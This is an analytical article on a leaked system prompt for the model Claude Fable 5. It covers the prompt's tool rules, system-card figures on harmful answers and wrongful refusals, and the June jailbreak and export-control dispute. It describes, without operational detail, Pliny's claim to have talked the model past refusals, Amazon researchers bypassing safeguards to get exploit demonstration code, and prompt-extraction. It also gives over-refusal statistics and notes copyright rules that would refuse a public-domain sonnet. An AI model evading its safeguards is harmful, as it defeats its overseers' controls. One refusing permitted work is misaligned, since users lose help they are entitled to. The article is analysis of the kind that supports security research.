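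It also points to another probable gap in the captures. The tool is missing from both PaperAgent's list of 18 and the 23 tools in the claude.ai capture. Anthropic may have made it available only in some sessions, or added it only after a conversation turned hostile. Otherwise, both captures lost the same definition, and comparing them could not have revealed the loss.

### Pliny's record with other models

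On 24 July, Pliny posted a capture of the prompt for a later model, Claude Opus 5. It included the paragraph about the export controls that had forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The paragraph is long and has some distinctive wording. For instance, Claude should confirm the suspension "accurately and matter-of-factly" and otherwise treat the controls like any other current political topic. Willison (2026) quoted the same paragraph from the Opus 5 prompt on 9 August, and the wording matched Pliny's capture.

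Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French edition of its documentation page for the model, has the paragraph Willison quoted, in English, under the date 24 July, the day of Pliny's post. The page gives no time of day, so it is unclear which was public first, as with the Fable 5 prompt. Pliny's post may therefore not have been a prediction, even though it came 16 days before Willison's quotation.

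Even a clear success for Pliny would concern a passage that Anthropic publishes. It would show that Pliny can obtain real prompts, which makes it less likely that the Fable 5 tool instructions were invented outright, but it would not show that a model recited them accurately. A more relevant success would be a passage that appeared in one of Pliny's captures months before it appeared in Anthropic's documentation.

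A fair record also has to include the failures, which are harder to notice because most of Pliny's posts have no official version to compare them with. The Fable 5 file is a partial failure because it lacks the child-safety rules.

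## Reading the instructions that were not published

The unpublished part of the posted text is mostly a manual for the chat app. *Claude Fable 5 System Prompt* (Kuberwastaken, 2026) is a copy stored on 10 June, and the middle column of the table gives each group's approximate share of its characters. A model probably recited the text, so the wording of any single rule may differ from what Anthropic sent.

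| Group | Share of characters | Share of lines, by PaperAgent's count |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | 30% | 46% |
| Behaviour rules, mostly also in the published prompt | 17% | 9% |
| Web search and citation | 15% | 9%, including copyright |
| Files and the Linux workspace | 15% | 8% |
| Copyright limits | 6% | Counted with search |
| Image search | 5% | Not given |
| Calls from apps to Claude | 4.5% | 10% |
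| Suggestions of outside apps | 3% | Not given |
| Stored data in artifacts | 3% | 5% |
| Memory | 0.2% | Not given |

Tool definitions take up nearly half of the file's lines but less than a third of its characters. Characters are the better guide to how much Claude has to read, because tool definitions are full of short lines that exaggerate their share of the line count.

### Tool definitions

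Some of the 18 tools in the posted text have very short descriptions. The one for web search is just "Search the web", because the rules for searching are elsewhere.

Other instructions explain in detail when Claude should use a tool. One tool shows buttons that let the user answer a question with a tap. If somebody wants a workout plan, Claude should show buttons for goals and available time. It shouldn't show buttons to somebody complaining about a bad day or somebody asking whether to learn Python or JavaScript, since the latter wants a recommendation. Claude may ask up to three questions this way, with two to four options each, and must then stop writing and wait.

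The instructions usually apply to a particular type of request. Claude should check the weather for a person who asks about an umbrella or plans a day outdoors, but not for one who asks about the climate. The sports tool covers 20 leagues and competitions, and Claude should fetch the score before answering and not assume it remembers who plays for which team. For a difficult email, the posted text has Claude draft two or three versions that lead to different outcomes, such as "Disagree and commit" and "Push for alignment", rather than one message in several tones.

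Many of the warnings are about mechanical errors. To put a restaurant on a map, Claude has to copy the place's identifier exactly from an earlier search, including capital letters. The editing tool replaces text only if that text occurs exactly once in the file. The tool that opens web pages accepts only addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier search or page returned. One likely reason is that a malicious page could otherwise cause Claude to send private information to a stranger by including it in an invented address.

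The definitions and the rules sometimes conflict. The image search tool accepts requests for three to five images, but the rules for using it set a maximum of four. This conflict is harmless because Claude can satisfy both by asking for three or four.

### Files and the Linux workspace

According to the posted text, Claude has a Linux computer on which it can run commands and edit files. It should use the computer when a request calls for a file or for running code, and should start by reading the relevant skill. The posted text describes nine skills, for Word documents, spreadsheets, slides and so on, but doesn't include the skill files. Claude should read the skill first even for formats it knows well, because the skills record facts about this particular workspace, such as which libraries it has.

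Claude then drafts in one folder, copies the finished work to another and calls a tool that shows it to the user. Users cannot see the drafts folder, so if Claude skips the last two steps, it may announce a finished presentation that the user cannot open.

Claude should decide whether to make a file based on what the user will do with the text. A blog post should go in a file, even if the user wants only 200 words and ends the request with "lol", because people publish blog posts elsewhere. A formal strategic analysis should stay in the chat, because people will read it there. Claude should make a Word document only on a clear signal, since making one takes far more time than writing plain text.

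The rules in this group conflict in several places. Under one rule, Claude puts any code over 10 lines in a file. Under another, it keeps code of up to 20 lines in the chat if the code answers a question, so both rules apply to a 15-line script that answers one. Claude is supposed to edit "the actual uploaded file" when somebody asks for corrections, but the uploads folder is read-only, so it has to edit a copy. In two of the worked examples, Claude opens skills for data analysis and Markdown, a simple text format, but neither is among the nine skills listed. A model that followed those examples literally might waste a step looking for a file that does not exist.

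Commands on this computer can reach only 22 listed domains, mostly sites that host software packages. If Claude needs another site, it should tell the user that the network settings can be changed.

### Web search and citation

Claude should search when the answer could have changed since its training data ended. The posted text rules out a search for Pythagoras' theorem but requires one for the head of a company, even if the same person probably still holds the job.

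The strictest search rule covers names Claude does not recognise. If somebody asks whether a new film is worth watching and Claude doesn't recognise the title, it must search before giving an opinion, even if it knows the earlier films in the series, because an unfamiliar name is almost certainly newer than its training. The posted text also gives this reason: "Searching costs seconds. Confabulating costs the user's trust." Without such a rule, a model can easily invent a plausible plot.

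Search queries should be one to six words long, and Claude should open the full page when a snippet is too short. It should generally believe surprising results, such as an unexpected death, because real news often contradicts what a model learned in training. It should be more sceptical about pseudoscience, contested political events and product recommendations, where misleading pages often rank highly. If a user wants to know who is in a photo, Claude must keep names out of its searches.

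Under the posted text's rules for image search, Claude should add pictures when they help, for example to an answer about Tokyo's sights, and leave them out of answers about code. The rules prohibit film stills, celebrity photos and most pictures of paintings, but allow a photo of a painting hanging in a museum.

When Claude uses search results in an answer, it must attach a hidden label to every claim taken from them, giving the numbers of the document and sentence that support it. Under the posted text, Claude should also put these claims in its own words, including short phrases. However, the copyright rules allow one short quotation per source, and their worked example puts "70 kilometers per decade" in quotation marks inside one of these labels. The instructions therefore conflict on whether Claude may quote a four-word phrase.

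### Copyright limits

The posted text limits Claude to one quotation of fewer than 15 words from each source, after which it must paraphrase. It also bars Claude from copying an article's structure and from reproducing any part of a song or poem. These limits apply to every response, and only safety takes precedence over them, but they matter most when Claude works from search results or when somebody asks for lyrics. In one example, a parent asks for the first verse of "Let It Go" for a daughter's birthday party, and Claude declines and offers to write an original poem about an ice princess.

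The posted text repeats the 15-word limit on quotations at least six times, mostly with warnings in capitals. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compared system prompts to warning signs, which suggest that somebody once did what they forbid. By that reasoning, earlier models probably quoted too much and Anthropic kept adding warnings. This is a guess, since a company could also write such rules out of legal caution before anything went wrong.

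If Claude follows the limits literally, it will refuse some harmless requests. The ban on poems has no exception for old ones, so somebody who asks for a Shakespeare sonnet would get a discussion of its themes. The posted text gives copyright as the reason for the ban, but Shakespeare's sonnets are out of copyright. The rule on summaries is hard to apply because it bars summaries of 30 words or more that could replace the original, yet allows summaries of two or three sentences, which can easily exceed 30 words. Claude has to judge whether a reader would still need the article.

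### Memory

Pliny's account had memory switched off, so the posted text has only two lines about memory. Those lines at least let Claude answer accurately when a user asks why it has forgotten last week's conversation.

The 0.2% in the table therefore does not apply to users with memory on. The longer copy that Sankrityayan read includes an instruction for Claude to use what it remembers the way a colleague would. Memory stays off in incognito chats, and a dedicated tool edits stored memories. The main danger is that a stored note may contain an instruction, and Claude is supposed to ignore such instructions.

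### Stored data in artifacts

An artifact normally loses its data when the user closes it. If a user wants a journal, a habit tracker or a leaderboard, the posted text has Claude use a storage service that keeps data between sessions. The service can read, save, delete and list entries.

Each entry has a key, which is the name that the app uses to find it again, and a value, which is the data itself. The posted text sets these conditions:

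- Keys must be under 200 characters, without spaces, slashes or quotation marks.
- Values must be text and under 5 MB for each key.
- Data is personal by default, so only the current user can see it.
- Shared data is visible to everybody who uses the artifact, and Claude should tell users this.

A leaderboard needs shared storage, but a journal stored that way would show each person's entries to everyone else who opened it. The posted text therefore tells Claude to specify each time whether storage is shared, although some of its code examples rely on the default.

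The service also limits how often an app can make requests, so Claude should store related data together. For example, it should store a drawing board of 48 by 48 squares under a single key, not as 2,304 separate entries. But when two people save at the same time, the service keeps only the last save, so if two friends colour different squares of a shared board, the later save can replace the whole board and erase the other friend's square.

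An app can also break when it reads a missing key, because this produces an error instead of an empty result. A habit tracker that does not handle the error could crash the first time somebody opens it.

Claude must not use the browser's own storage, which does not work in artifacts. If a user asks for it, the posted text has Claude explain the problem and either offer to keep the data in memory for the session or suggest running the code elsewhere. That passage does not mention the storage service, which would often be a better solution. The passage may be older than the service.

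### Calls from artifacts to Claude

A user who asks for an "AI-powered" app can get an artifact that sends its own requests to Claude, which the posted text calls "Claudeception". For example, a user might ask for a text adventure in which Claude invents what happens after each move. Fable 5 writes the game's code, but the game calls Claude Sonnet 4 to write the story, so the story is poor evidence of how well Fable 5 writes.

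The Claude instance that the game calls has no memory of earlier requests. The posted text therefore requires the app to send everything relevant each time, including the player's health, possessions and earlier moves. If the app leaves out the possessions, Claude's next response may omit a sword the player already has.

Apps often need structured data that code can read, so Claude should request an answer in that format only, remove any stray formatting and handle errors. An answer longer than the limit of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, would stop partway through, leaving data that the app probably couldn't read. The posted text covers errors in general but doesn't mention this problem.

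### Suggestions of outside apps, and a request for a hike

A connector is a link that lets Claude use an outside service, such as a calendar or a trail guide. Under the posted text, Claude simply uses work tools that the user has already connected. The rules are stricter for consumer services such as music, restaurant bookings and rides. Even when one of these is connected, Claude has to show the available options and wait for the user to choose, unless the user named the service, has just chosen it or has an established preference. A user who needs a ride in 20 minutes still gets a choice of companies. Claude should not suggest shopping services unless the user names one.

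Suppose that a user types "find me a hike on HikeService", which is the posted text's made-up trail guide, and has not connected that service. The rules lead to these steps:

1. Claude searches the connector directory. It does not open a browser yet, because connecting takes one click and the posted text considers that "always better than browsing".
2. If HikeService is in the directory, Claude shows it with a button to connect and an option to decline. It adds a short line and stops writing.
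3. If the user picks HikeService, the choice reaches Claude as a new message. Claude can then use the service to look for hikes.
4. If HikeService is not in the directory, Claude opens the most suitable web address in a browser, without describing its plan first.

The last step may not have been possible in Pliny's session, because the browser tool is not among the 18 definitions. Two of those definitions differ on what Claude should do after an unsuccessful search. Under one, Claude uses the browser for bookings and similar tasks but answers requests for information directly. Under the other, Claude always answers directly. A request for a hike is closer to a request for information, so Claude might reasonably search the web and recommend a trail.

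If HikeService were already connected, Claude could use it at once, because the user named it. If the user asked only for a hike near Mount Tamalpais in California, Claude would have to offer a choice even with HikeService connected. If the user asked which backpack to buy, Claude should not search the directory, because the user wants an opinion.

These rules make it harder for Claude to steer customers towards one company, but they do not make every service equally visible. Anthropic confirms in its connector documentation that Claude recommends connectors in chats and that the directory ranks them by usage, so popular services may still appear first. It also warns that the "verified" label does not mean a connector has passed a security audit, so a suggestion from Claude is not an assurance that the service is safe.

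### Whether the file shows an agent system

Claude can fairly be called an agent in the chat app, where "agent" means a model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. The hike request works this way. An agent in this sense is still a model, so the popular claim that the file shows Fable 5 is "not a model" but an agent system does not follow.

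The posted text contains nothing about Fable 5's weights. To search the web, Claude writes a request, and software outside the model runs the search. Anthropic could delete all 18 tool definitions without changing the weights, or use the same tools with a different model. According to the posted text, users can switch models in the middle of a conversation, so the chat app does not depend on Fable 5 in particular. Fable 5 does not depend on the chat app's tools either, since developers who use it through Anthropic's programming interface define their own, as PaperAgent points out.

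Anthropic also distinguishes the model from the material around it, a distinction Sankrityayan puts well by calling the posted file "a rulebook, not a brain". Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes the text Claude receives as assembled from the system prompt, skills, memory and other sources. The launch announcement and the posted text both call Fable 5 a model.

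HIROKI II makes a milder claim in *Inside Fable 5*, that the prompt is "a modular operating system disguised as a prompt". The comparison helps show how the file is divided, but an operating system enforces its rules, and software seems to enforce only some of the rules in the posted text, such as the read-only folders and the list of permitted websites. Others, such as the limit of one quotation per source, are requests that Claude may fail to follow. HIROKI II also argues that the parts work independently and do not interfere with one another, which is hard to reconcile with the conflicts over quotations and short pieces of code.

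AlphaSignal reads the file as a manual for long-running agent work. The Linux workspace and some other parts fit that description. But Claude is instructed to suggest a separate Research feature for any question that needs 20 or more tool calls, and the files it creates disappear between tasks. Many of the tools are for short errands such as finding a recipe or a football score. AlphaSignal has better evidence in Anthropic's account of how Stripe, a payments company, used Fable 5 to convert 50 million lines of code in a day. That account is evidence of the model's abilities and does not depend on the posted text.

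Fable 5 is one model within the chat service, and the file does not describe a team of cooperating models. None of the 18 tools lets Claude start another copy of itself to share the work, and the calls to Sonnet 4 are for apps that the user asked for. The service also includes classifiers and the Opus model that answers flagged requests, so "system" is a reasonable word for the service as a whole.

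## Measuring what a system prompt changes in a model

A model may not follow its instructions, so reading a system prompt does not show how much it matters. Measuring its effect requires giving the same model the same requests with and without the prompt, as Anthropic does before its releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report published at launch, compares the model on the API (the programming interface for developers), where it had no system prompt, with the model on claude.ai, where it had a near-final version of the launch prompt.

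### Harmful answers and wrongful refusals

The main test uses single requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. One set of requests is harmful or clearly breaks the policy. An answer to these counts as harmless if it does not help with the harm, whether the model refuses or steers the user towards something safe. The other set covers the same areas with sensitive but legitimate requests, and Anthropic counts how many the model refuses.

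| Model | Harmless answers, API | Harmless answers, claude.ai | Wrongful refusals, API | Wrongful refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.49% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 97.71% | 98.29% | 0.40% | 0.91% |

The system prompt cut Fable 5's harmful answers by about half, from 3.06% to 1.49% of harmful requests. The change is small in absolute terms because the model already did well without a prompt. Wrongful refusals rose from 0.01% to 0.49% of legitimate requests. Harmful answers from Opus 4.8 also fell by about half, but its wrongful refusals rose less, from 0.35% to 0.49%, because it already refused more without a prompt. With their prompts, the two models scored almost the same on both measures.

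Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on how many of the sensitive requests are harmful. If one in a hundred is, the claude.ai setup would prevent one or two harmful answers and cause about 48 wrongful refusals in 10,000 sensitive requests. The two numbers would be equal only if about 23% of the requests were harmful. However, one harmful answer can matter far more than dozens of refusals. People making ordinary requests are unlikely to notice either effect.

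### Separating the prompt from the classifiers

The prompt may not have caused all of the change. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its classifiers and model switching active, so some of the harmless answers on claude.ai may have come from Opus 4.8 after a fallback.

It is less clear whether the classifiers were also active on the API. Anthropic says "Fable 5" in the report means the model with its safeguards, which suggests they were. But by default the API blocks a flagged request instead of passing it to Opus, so the two setups could still have handled flagged requests differently.

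Anthropic tested Mythos 5 without the safeguards. On the API, it gave harmless answers to 97.09% of the harmful requests and refused 0.03% of the legitimate ones, almost the same as Fable 5. So either the classifiers were off in Fable 5's API test, or they made almost no difference to these requests. If they made almost no difference on the API, they probably made little difference on claude.ai, and the prompt accounts for most of the improvement there. If they were off, the classifiers could account for some of that improvement.

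Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes a cleaner test. Anthropic ran it without the additional production safeguards, and the model reasoned before answering in both setups. Harmless answers rose from 94.67% without a system prompt to 99.53% on claude.ai, so harmful answers fell by about 91%, from 533 to 47 in every 10,000. Wrongful refusals rose from zero to 0.34%.

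This percentage doesn't apply to Fable 5, since both the model and the prompt had changed. Fable 5.1 also had more room to improve, mostly because of its answers about illegal drugs. Anthropic grades these strictly and failed many for containing practical detail, even though they discouraged drug use. Still, the test is good evidence that a prompt can greatly reduce harmful answers without classifiers.

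For its July report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also tested the model without its production safeguards. Harmless answers rose from 96.34% to 98.54%, and wrongful refusals from 0.09% to 0.47%. This comparison has a smaller flaw: the API figures average runs with and without reasoning, while the claude.ai figures include only runs with reasoning.

The September report also gives new claude.ai figures for Fable 5 of 99.54% harmless answers and 0.59% wrongful refusals. Anthropic attributes changes in older models' results to routine test updates, but that probably doesn't explain the new Fable 5 figures, because its API figures are identical to June's and new test questions would normally have changed those too. Anthropic more likely repeated only the claude.ai run, perhaps with a newer prompt or without the classifiers. The new figures show a reduction of about 85% in harmful answers, so the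 reduction of one half describes a particular test in early June and may not hold for later versions of the prompt.

### Self-harm, child safety and disordered eating

An average over 16 areas can hide a large effect in one of them. Anthropic also tests longer conversations. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The table gives the pass rates Anthropic reported in June, with its margins of error in percentage points.

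| Subject and model | API, no prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Suicide and self-harm, Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Child safety, Fable 5 | 88% (± 5) | 96% (± 3) |
| Child safety, Opus 4.8 | 89% (± 3) | 96% (± 2) |
| Child safety, Sonnet 4.6 | 92% (± 3) | 85% (± 4) |

The self-harm result is by far the largest. If the margins of error are the usual 95% ones, they imply that Anthropic ran only about 50 conversations, and that Fable 5 failed about 21 without the system prompt and two with it. Even in so small a sample, the difference is too large to be chance. Fable 5's new classifiers are also unlikely to explain it, since they detect subjects such as cybersecurity and biology.

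On single requests about self-harm, Fable 5 already scored 99.34% without a system prompt and 99.95% on claude.ai. Its weakness was therefore mostly in long conversations, where an unhelpful remark can come many messages after a good first answer.

In child safety tests, Fable 5 responded safely to every harmful single-turn request with or without a system prompt, so the prompt could improve results only in long conversations. In one scenario, a user asked for the warning signs of grooming. Without a system prompt, the model identified the risk of misuse and added warnings, but still gave more detail than Anthropic's reviewers wanted. In a few other cases, the visible summary of its reasoning contained sensitive material that the answer rightly left out. Anthropic reports that the claude.ai prompt largely resolved these problems.

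Sonnet 4.6 did worse on child safety with its system prompt than without one, and Anthropic does not explain why. In Anthropic's July tests, Opus 5 passed 91% of conversations about election manipulation both with and without its prompt.

For disordered eating, Anthropic scored only single requests. With the system prompt, Fable 5's rate of harmful answers fell from 2.12% to 0.33%, with almost no increase in refusals. Reviewers who read the longer conversations found that, without the prompt, the model often brought up calorie counts or body measurements after a user described restrictive eating, usually while trying to convince the user that this was a disorder. The prompt largely stopped this. It also corrects the helpline, which matters because the model on the API may still name the one that has closed.

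Anthropic's summary that updates to the prompt "largely dealt with" the problems in self-harm and child safety is fair as a description of the scores. It is less accurate for one habit. Before launch, Anthropic changed the prompt to stop the model from doing four things in conversations about self-harm:

- suggesting substitute behaviours that clinicians dispute
- offering a diagnosis that the user had not mentioned
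- agreeing with a user's reasons for avoiding professional help
- describing self-harm as an effective way to cope

The first two became less common and the third improved somewhat. The fourth responded less to instructions, and Anthropic is considering changes to the model's training. Fable 5.1 still had the habit in September. Anthropic then added a more specific instruction for users who claim that self-harm works for them, but it helped only partly.

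The scores may also overstate how much the prompt helps. Anthropic revised the prompt to correct behaviour that its own reviewers had identified, then measured the result with the same kind of test. The improvement in real conversations could easily be smaller. Outside researchers could check this by writing test conversations that Anthropic had not seen.

None of these tests shows which sentences in the prompt changed the model's behavior, because Anthropic compared a whole prompt with no prompt. The relevant rules on self-harm and eating are in the part Anthropic publishes. The results therefore show very little about the effect of the rest of the posted text.

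### Why Anthropic shortened Claude Code's prompt

In July, Anthropic reported that it had removed over 80% of the system prompt of another product, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, "with no measurable loss on our coding evaluations". The removal may seem odd given the results above, and Anthropic did not publish the evaluation scores.

Thariq Shihipar, the Anthropic employee who wrote the report, gives several reasons. Claude Code often received conflicting instructions, such as one not to add comments to code and another to document it as appropriate. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to spend effort resolving the conflict first. Other rules existed to prevent mistakes that older models made. For example, the old prompt limited comments to one short line because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. That rule was bad for very complex code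 and ignored the user's preferences. The new prompt replaces it with an instruction to match the style of the surrounding code.

Shihipar also found that worked examples now narrow what the model tries. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, he said that this class of models "want a smaller system prompt". He said early prompts were short, with many examples and prohibitions, then grew as models became better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again. AlphaSignal, though drawing its lesson from a long prompt, likewise warns that long step-by-step instructions can interfere with a model that already has good habits.

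Anthropic moved some of the deleted text elsewhere. The instructions for reviewing and verifying code are now in skills, which Claude opens when it needs them, and some tool definitions now load only after Claude searches for them. A session that uses these features will therefore save less than 80%.

The coding results for the shorter prompt do not contradict the safety results, because the two tests measure different things. A coding evaluation mostly checks whether the model completes a programming task. A model could score just as well while writing longer comments or responding worse to a distressed user. The old rule on comments did have an effect, since Anthropic replaced it partly because it led to poor results in some cases.

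Anthropic has shortened some instructions in the chat prompt while adding others. Breunig compares the formatting rules for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The Fable 5 rules ban bullet points in reports and explanations unless the user asks for them, and require each bullet to be at least a sentence or two long. The Fable 5.1 rules are shorter and allow lists whenever they make complex material clearer, but they add a ban on formatting in friendly or emotional chats. Anthropic added its new instruction on self-harm at about the same time. It evidently saw less need to control lists, but still thought the model needed guidance for conversations about self-harm.

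A prompt also controls some kinds of behaviour better than others. Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, recommends using the prompt to change the length and tone of replies. But telling the model to answer directly without deliberating did not stop it from thinking when its effort setting, which controls how much it thinks, was at medium or above. Developers have to lower the setting instead. The guide also advises them to review instructions they wrote for earlier models, so Anthropic does not expect a prompt to work equally well on the next version of Claude.

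### Pasting the posted text into another model

Some users claimed that the posted text could turn a different model into Fable 5. Top Architect's *How One Line of Code Revived Claude Fable 5* describes how the developer Jamieson O'Reilly opened two windows running Opus 4.8, one with Pliny's file as its system prompt and the other with the default prompt. He asked both for a landing page in the style of Apple. The results differed in branding, tone and layout, and the article called the page made with Pliny's file "a completely different species".

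The article's comparison, which it calls a controlled experiment, did not include a window running Fable 5, so it could not show that either page resembled Fable 5's work. It used only one request and no scoring. A model can produce quite different designs from the same request, so one pair of pages is not enough to separate the file's effect from ordinary variation. Even if the difference was real, it may have come from removing Claude Code's default prompt, and a much shorter replacement might have done the same. The article is also unreliable elsewhere, dating the file to April 2024 and calling Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, the chief executive of Anthropic.

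*Reproducing Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and a Prompt*, from Old Zhang's AI Learning, claims that the same method reproduces about 90% of Fable 5's performance. It reports no test and does not explain what the 90% measures. It also concedes that Opus 4.8 still falls short in reasoning, vision and long texts, which are among the main reasons to prefer Fable 5.

The FrontierCode benchmark tests whether models can complete difficult programming tasks to the standard of professional software. Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* gives Anthropic's results for the hardest part, where Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, or 46% of Fable's score. To reach 90% of Fable's score, Opus would need about 26.4%, so the pasted text would have to nearly double its result. A set of rules about recipes, quotations and file folders seems unlikely to do that.

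GreenNode, a technology vendor, published a benchmark inspired by the same prompt. It ran 25 cases on a very small language model, using three arrangements of GreenNode's own short instructions. Loading only the instructions that a task needed reduced the average input from about 671 tokens to 478, which is useful for cutting prompt costs. The benchmark does not show whether the posted text improves a model's answers, because GreenNode did not give the model that text.

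No controlled comparison has surfaced. A convincing one would give the same varied tasks to Opus 4.8 with its normal prompt, Opus 4.8 with the posted text, and Fable 5. All three would need the same tools and several attempts at each task, and the graders should not know which setup produced which answer.

The testers would also have to record which model answered each request. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused some test requests or passed them to Opus 4.8, so independent evaluators could not readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a less capable model. The fallback rate varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench. On a test like that, Opus 4.8 with a pasted prompt might well match "Fable 5", because Opus would be answering in both cases.

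Some instructions in the posted text should work on another model. Opus 4.8 can follow rules about tone, bullet points and quotation length, as well as procedures such as drafting a file in one folder and copying it to another. A user might reasonably prefer the results. The model would probably also call itself Fable 5, because the prompt gives it that name, and this could make the imitation look more successful than it is.

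Giving the posted text to a second model does not transfer Claude Fable 5's weights, so the second model keeps its own knowledge and reasoning ability. The skill files and the software behind the tools would also be missing. The text can describe a weather tool, but if no program handles the request, the model will get no forecast and may make one up. Some of the text's facts would be wrong in the new setting, including the date and possibly the knowledge cutoff.

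Copying the prompt does not copy Fable 5's classifiers either. Pliny's version is also missing child-safety rules, so a developer who used it as a complete prompt would have to add them from Anthropic's published page.

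## Deciding whether the disclosure was a security failure

Pliny posted the prompt on the day Fable 5 was released and claimed a jailbreak a day later. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model and Anthropic shut it down. These events need to be judged separately, even though their timing may suggest that the disclosure led to the jailbreak and the jailbreak led to the export controls. A prompt can become public without any safeguard failing, and attackers don't need the prompt to defeat a safeguard.

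### Pliny's jailbreak claim

On 10 June, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. The spokesperson said a real jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to Anthropic, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused. Nearly all language models have this weakness, and exploiting it does not switch off the classifiers.

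Anthropic also examined the examples. It concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no case of anyone getting genuinely dangerous material past the safeguards.

Outsiders could verify very little of this. A chemist could judge from the screenshots whether the information was already public, but a screenshot is poor evidence of which model wrote an answer, and only Anthropic could search its usage records. Some answers could plausibly have come from Opus 4.8, which replies in Fable's place after a fallback. If so, the classifiers worked as intended in those cases. But the reply that SecurityWeek reports does not identify which screenshots were involved, so outsiders cannot check.

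The two sides were also using the word "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests and counts this training among its safeguards, so anyone who talks the model out of a refusal has defeated a safeguard. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) used the word more broadly. It defined a "minor jailbreak" as one that reaches only behaviour unlikely to do harm, and the company put every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then in that category. Pliny may well have found a minor jailbreak in this sense, but there is no good public evidence of a serious one.

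Some coverage made the prompt seem more closely connected to the jailbreak than it was. SecurityWeek says the posted text contains instructions that define the model's safety classifiers, which could suggest that Pliny had obtained their design. The text only lists reminders that Claude may receive when a classifier fires, and Anthropic publishes the same list. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* describes the jailbreak before the prompt, as if the jailbreak had produced it, but Pliny posted the prompt a day before announcing the jailbreak. Pliny may have used the prompt to prepare the jailbreak, though neither outlet reports this.

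### Amazon's report and the export controls

*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes what Anthropic told its customers on 12 June. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the directive (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

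According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration's public explanation was that hostile actors might jailbreak the models. Anthropic gives a more specific cause, saying the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. People familiar with Amazon's concerns gave much the same account to Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Amazon did not confirm it. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, a company spokesman says only that governments often seek Amazon's advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

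Pliny's jailbreak claim may have played a small part in the government's decision to impose controls. During the suspension, the security news site CyberScoop wrote that officials were reportedly alarmed by Amazon's report and by another researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days of its release. That description fits Pliny but could also fit someone else. When the government lifted the controls, CyberScoop attributed the restrictions to Amazon's report. None of these accounts lists the posted prompt as a cause.

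Anthropic's remedy, a newly trained classifier that blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, also had nothing to do with the prompt. If officials had been worried about the posted text, Anthropic would probably have described changing the prompt or trying to keep it private, but it describes neither.

The Amazon bypass was also probably not serious. Anthropic gave the same vulnerabilities to less capable models, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outside experts also doubted that the bypass justified the controls. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report, which Anthropic shared with her. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's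 Fable* (2026), she calls the government's response "way out of line" with what the report contains. She also signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, another security expert, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying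 that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, as Quartz also reported.

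The draft puts system prompts outside the scale altogether. Techniques that make Claude reveal its prompt "are not cybersecurity risks", Anthropic writes, and it does not intend to prevent them. It adds in brackets that "we even publish them ourselves". That remark covers only part of the posted text, because Anthropic publishes the core prompt but not the tool definitions. The way the scale measures harm is a better reason for the exclusion. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four points:

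- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack that the same technique works on.
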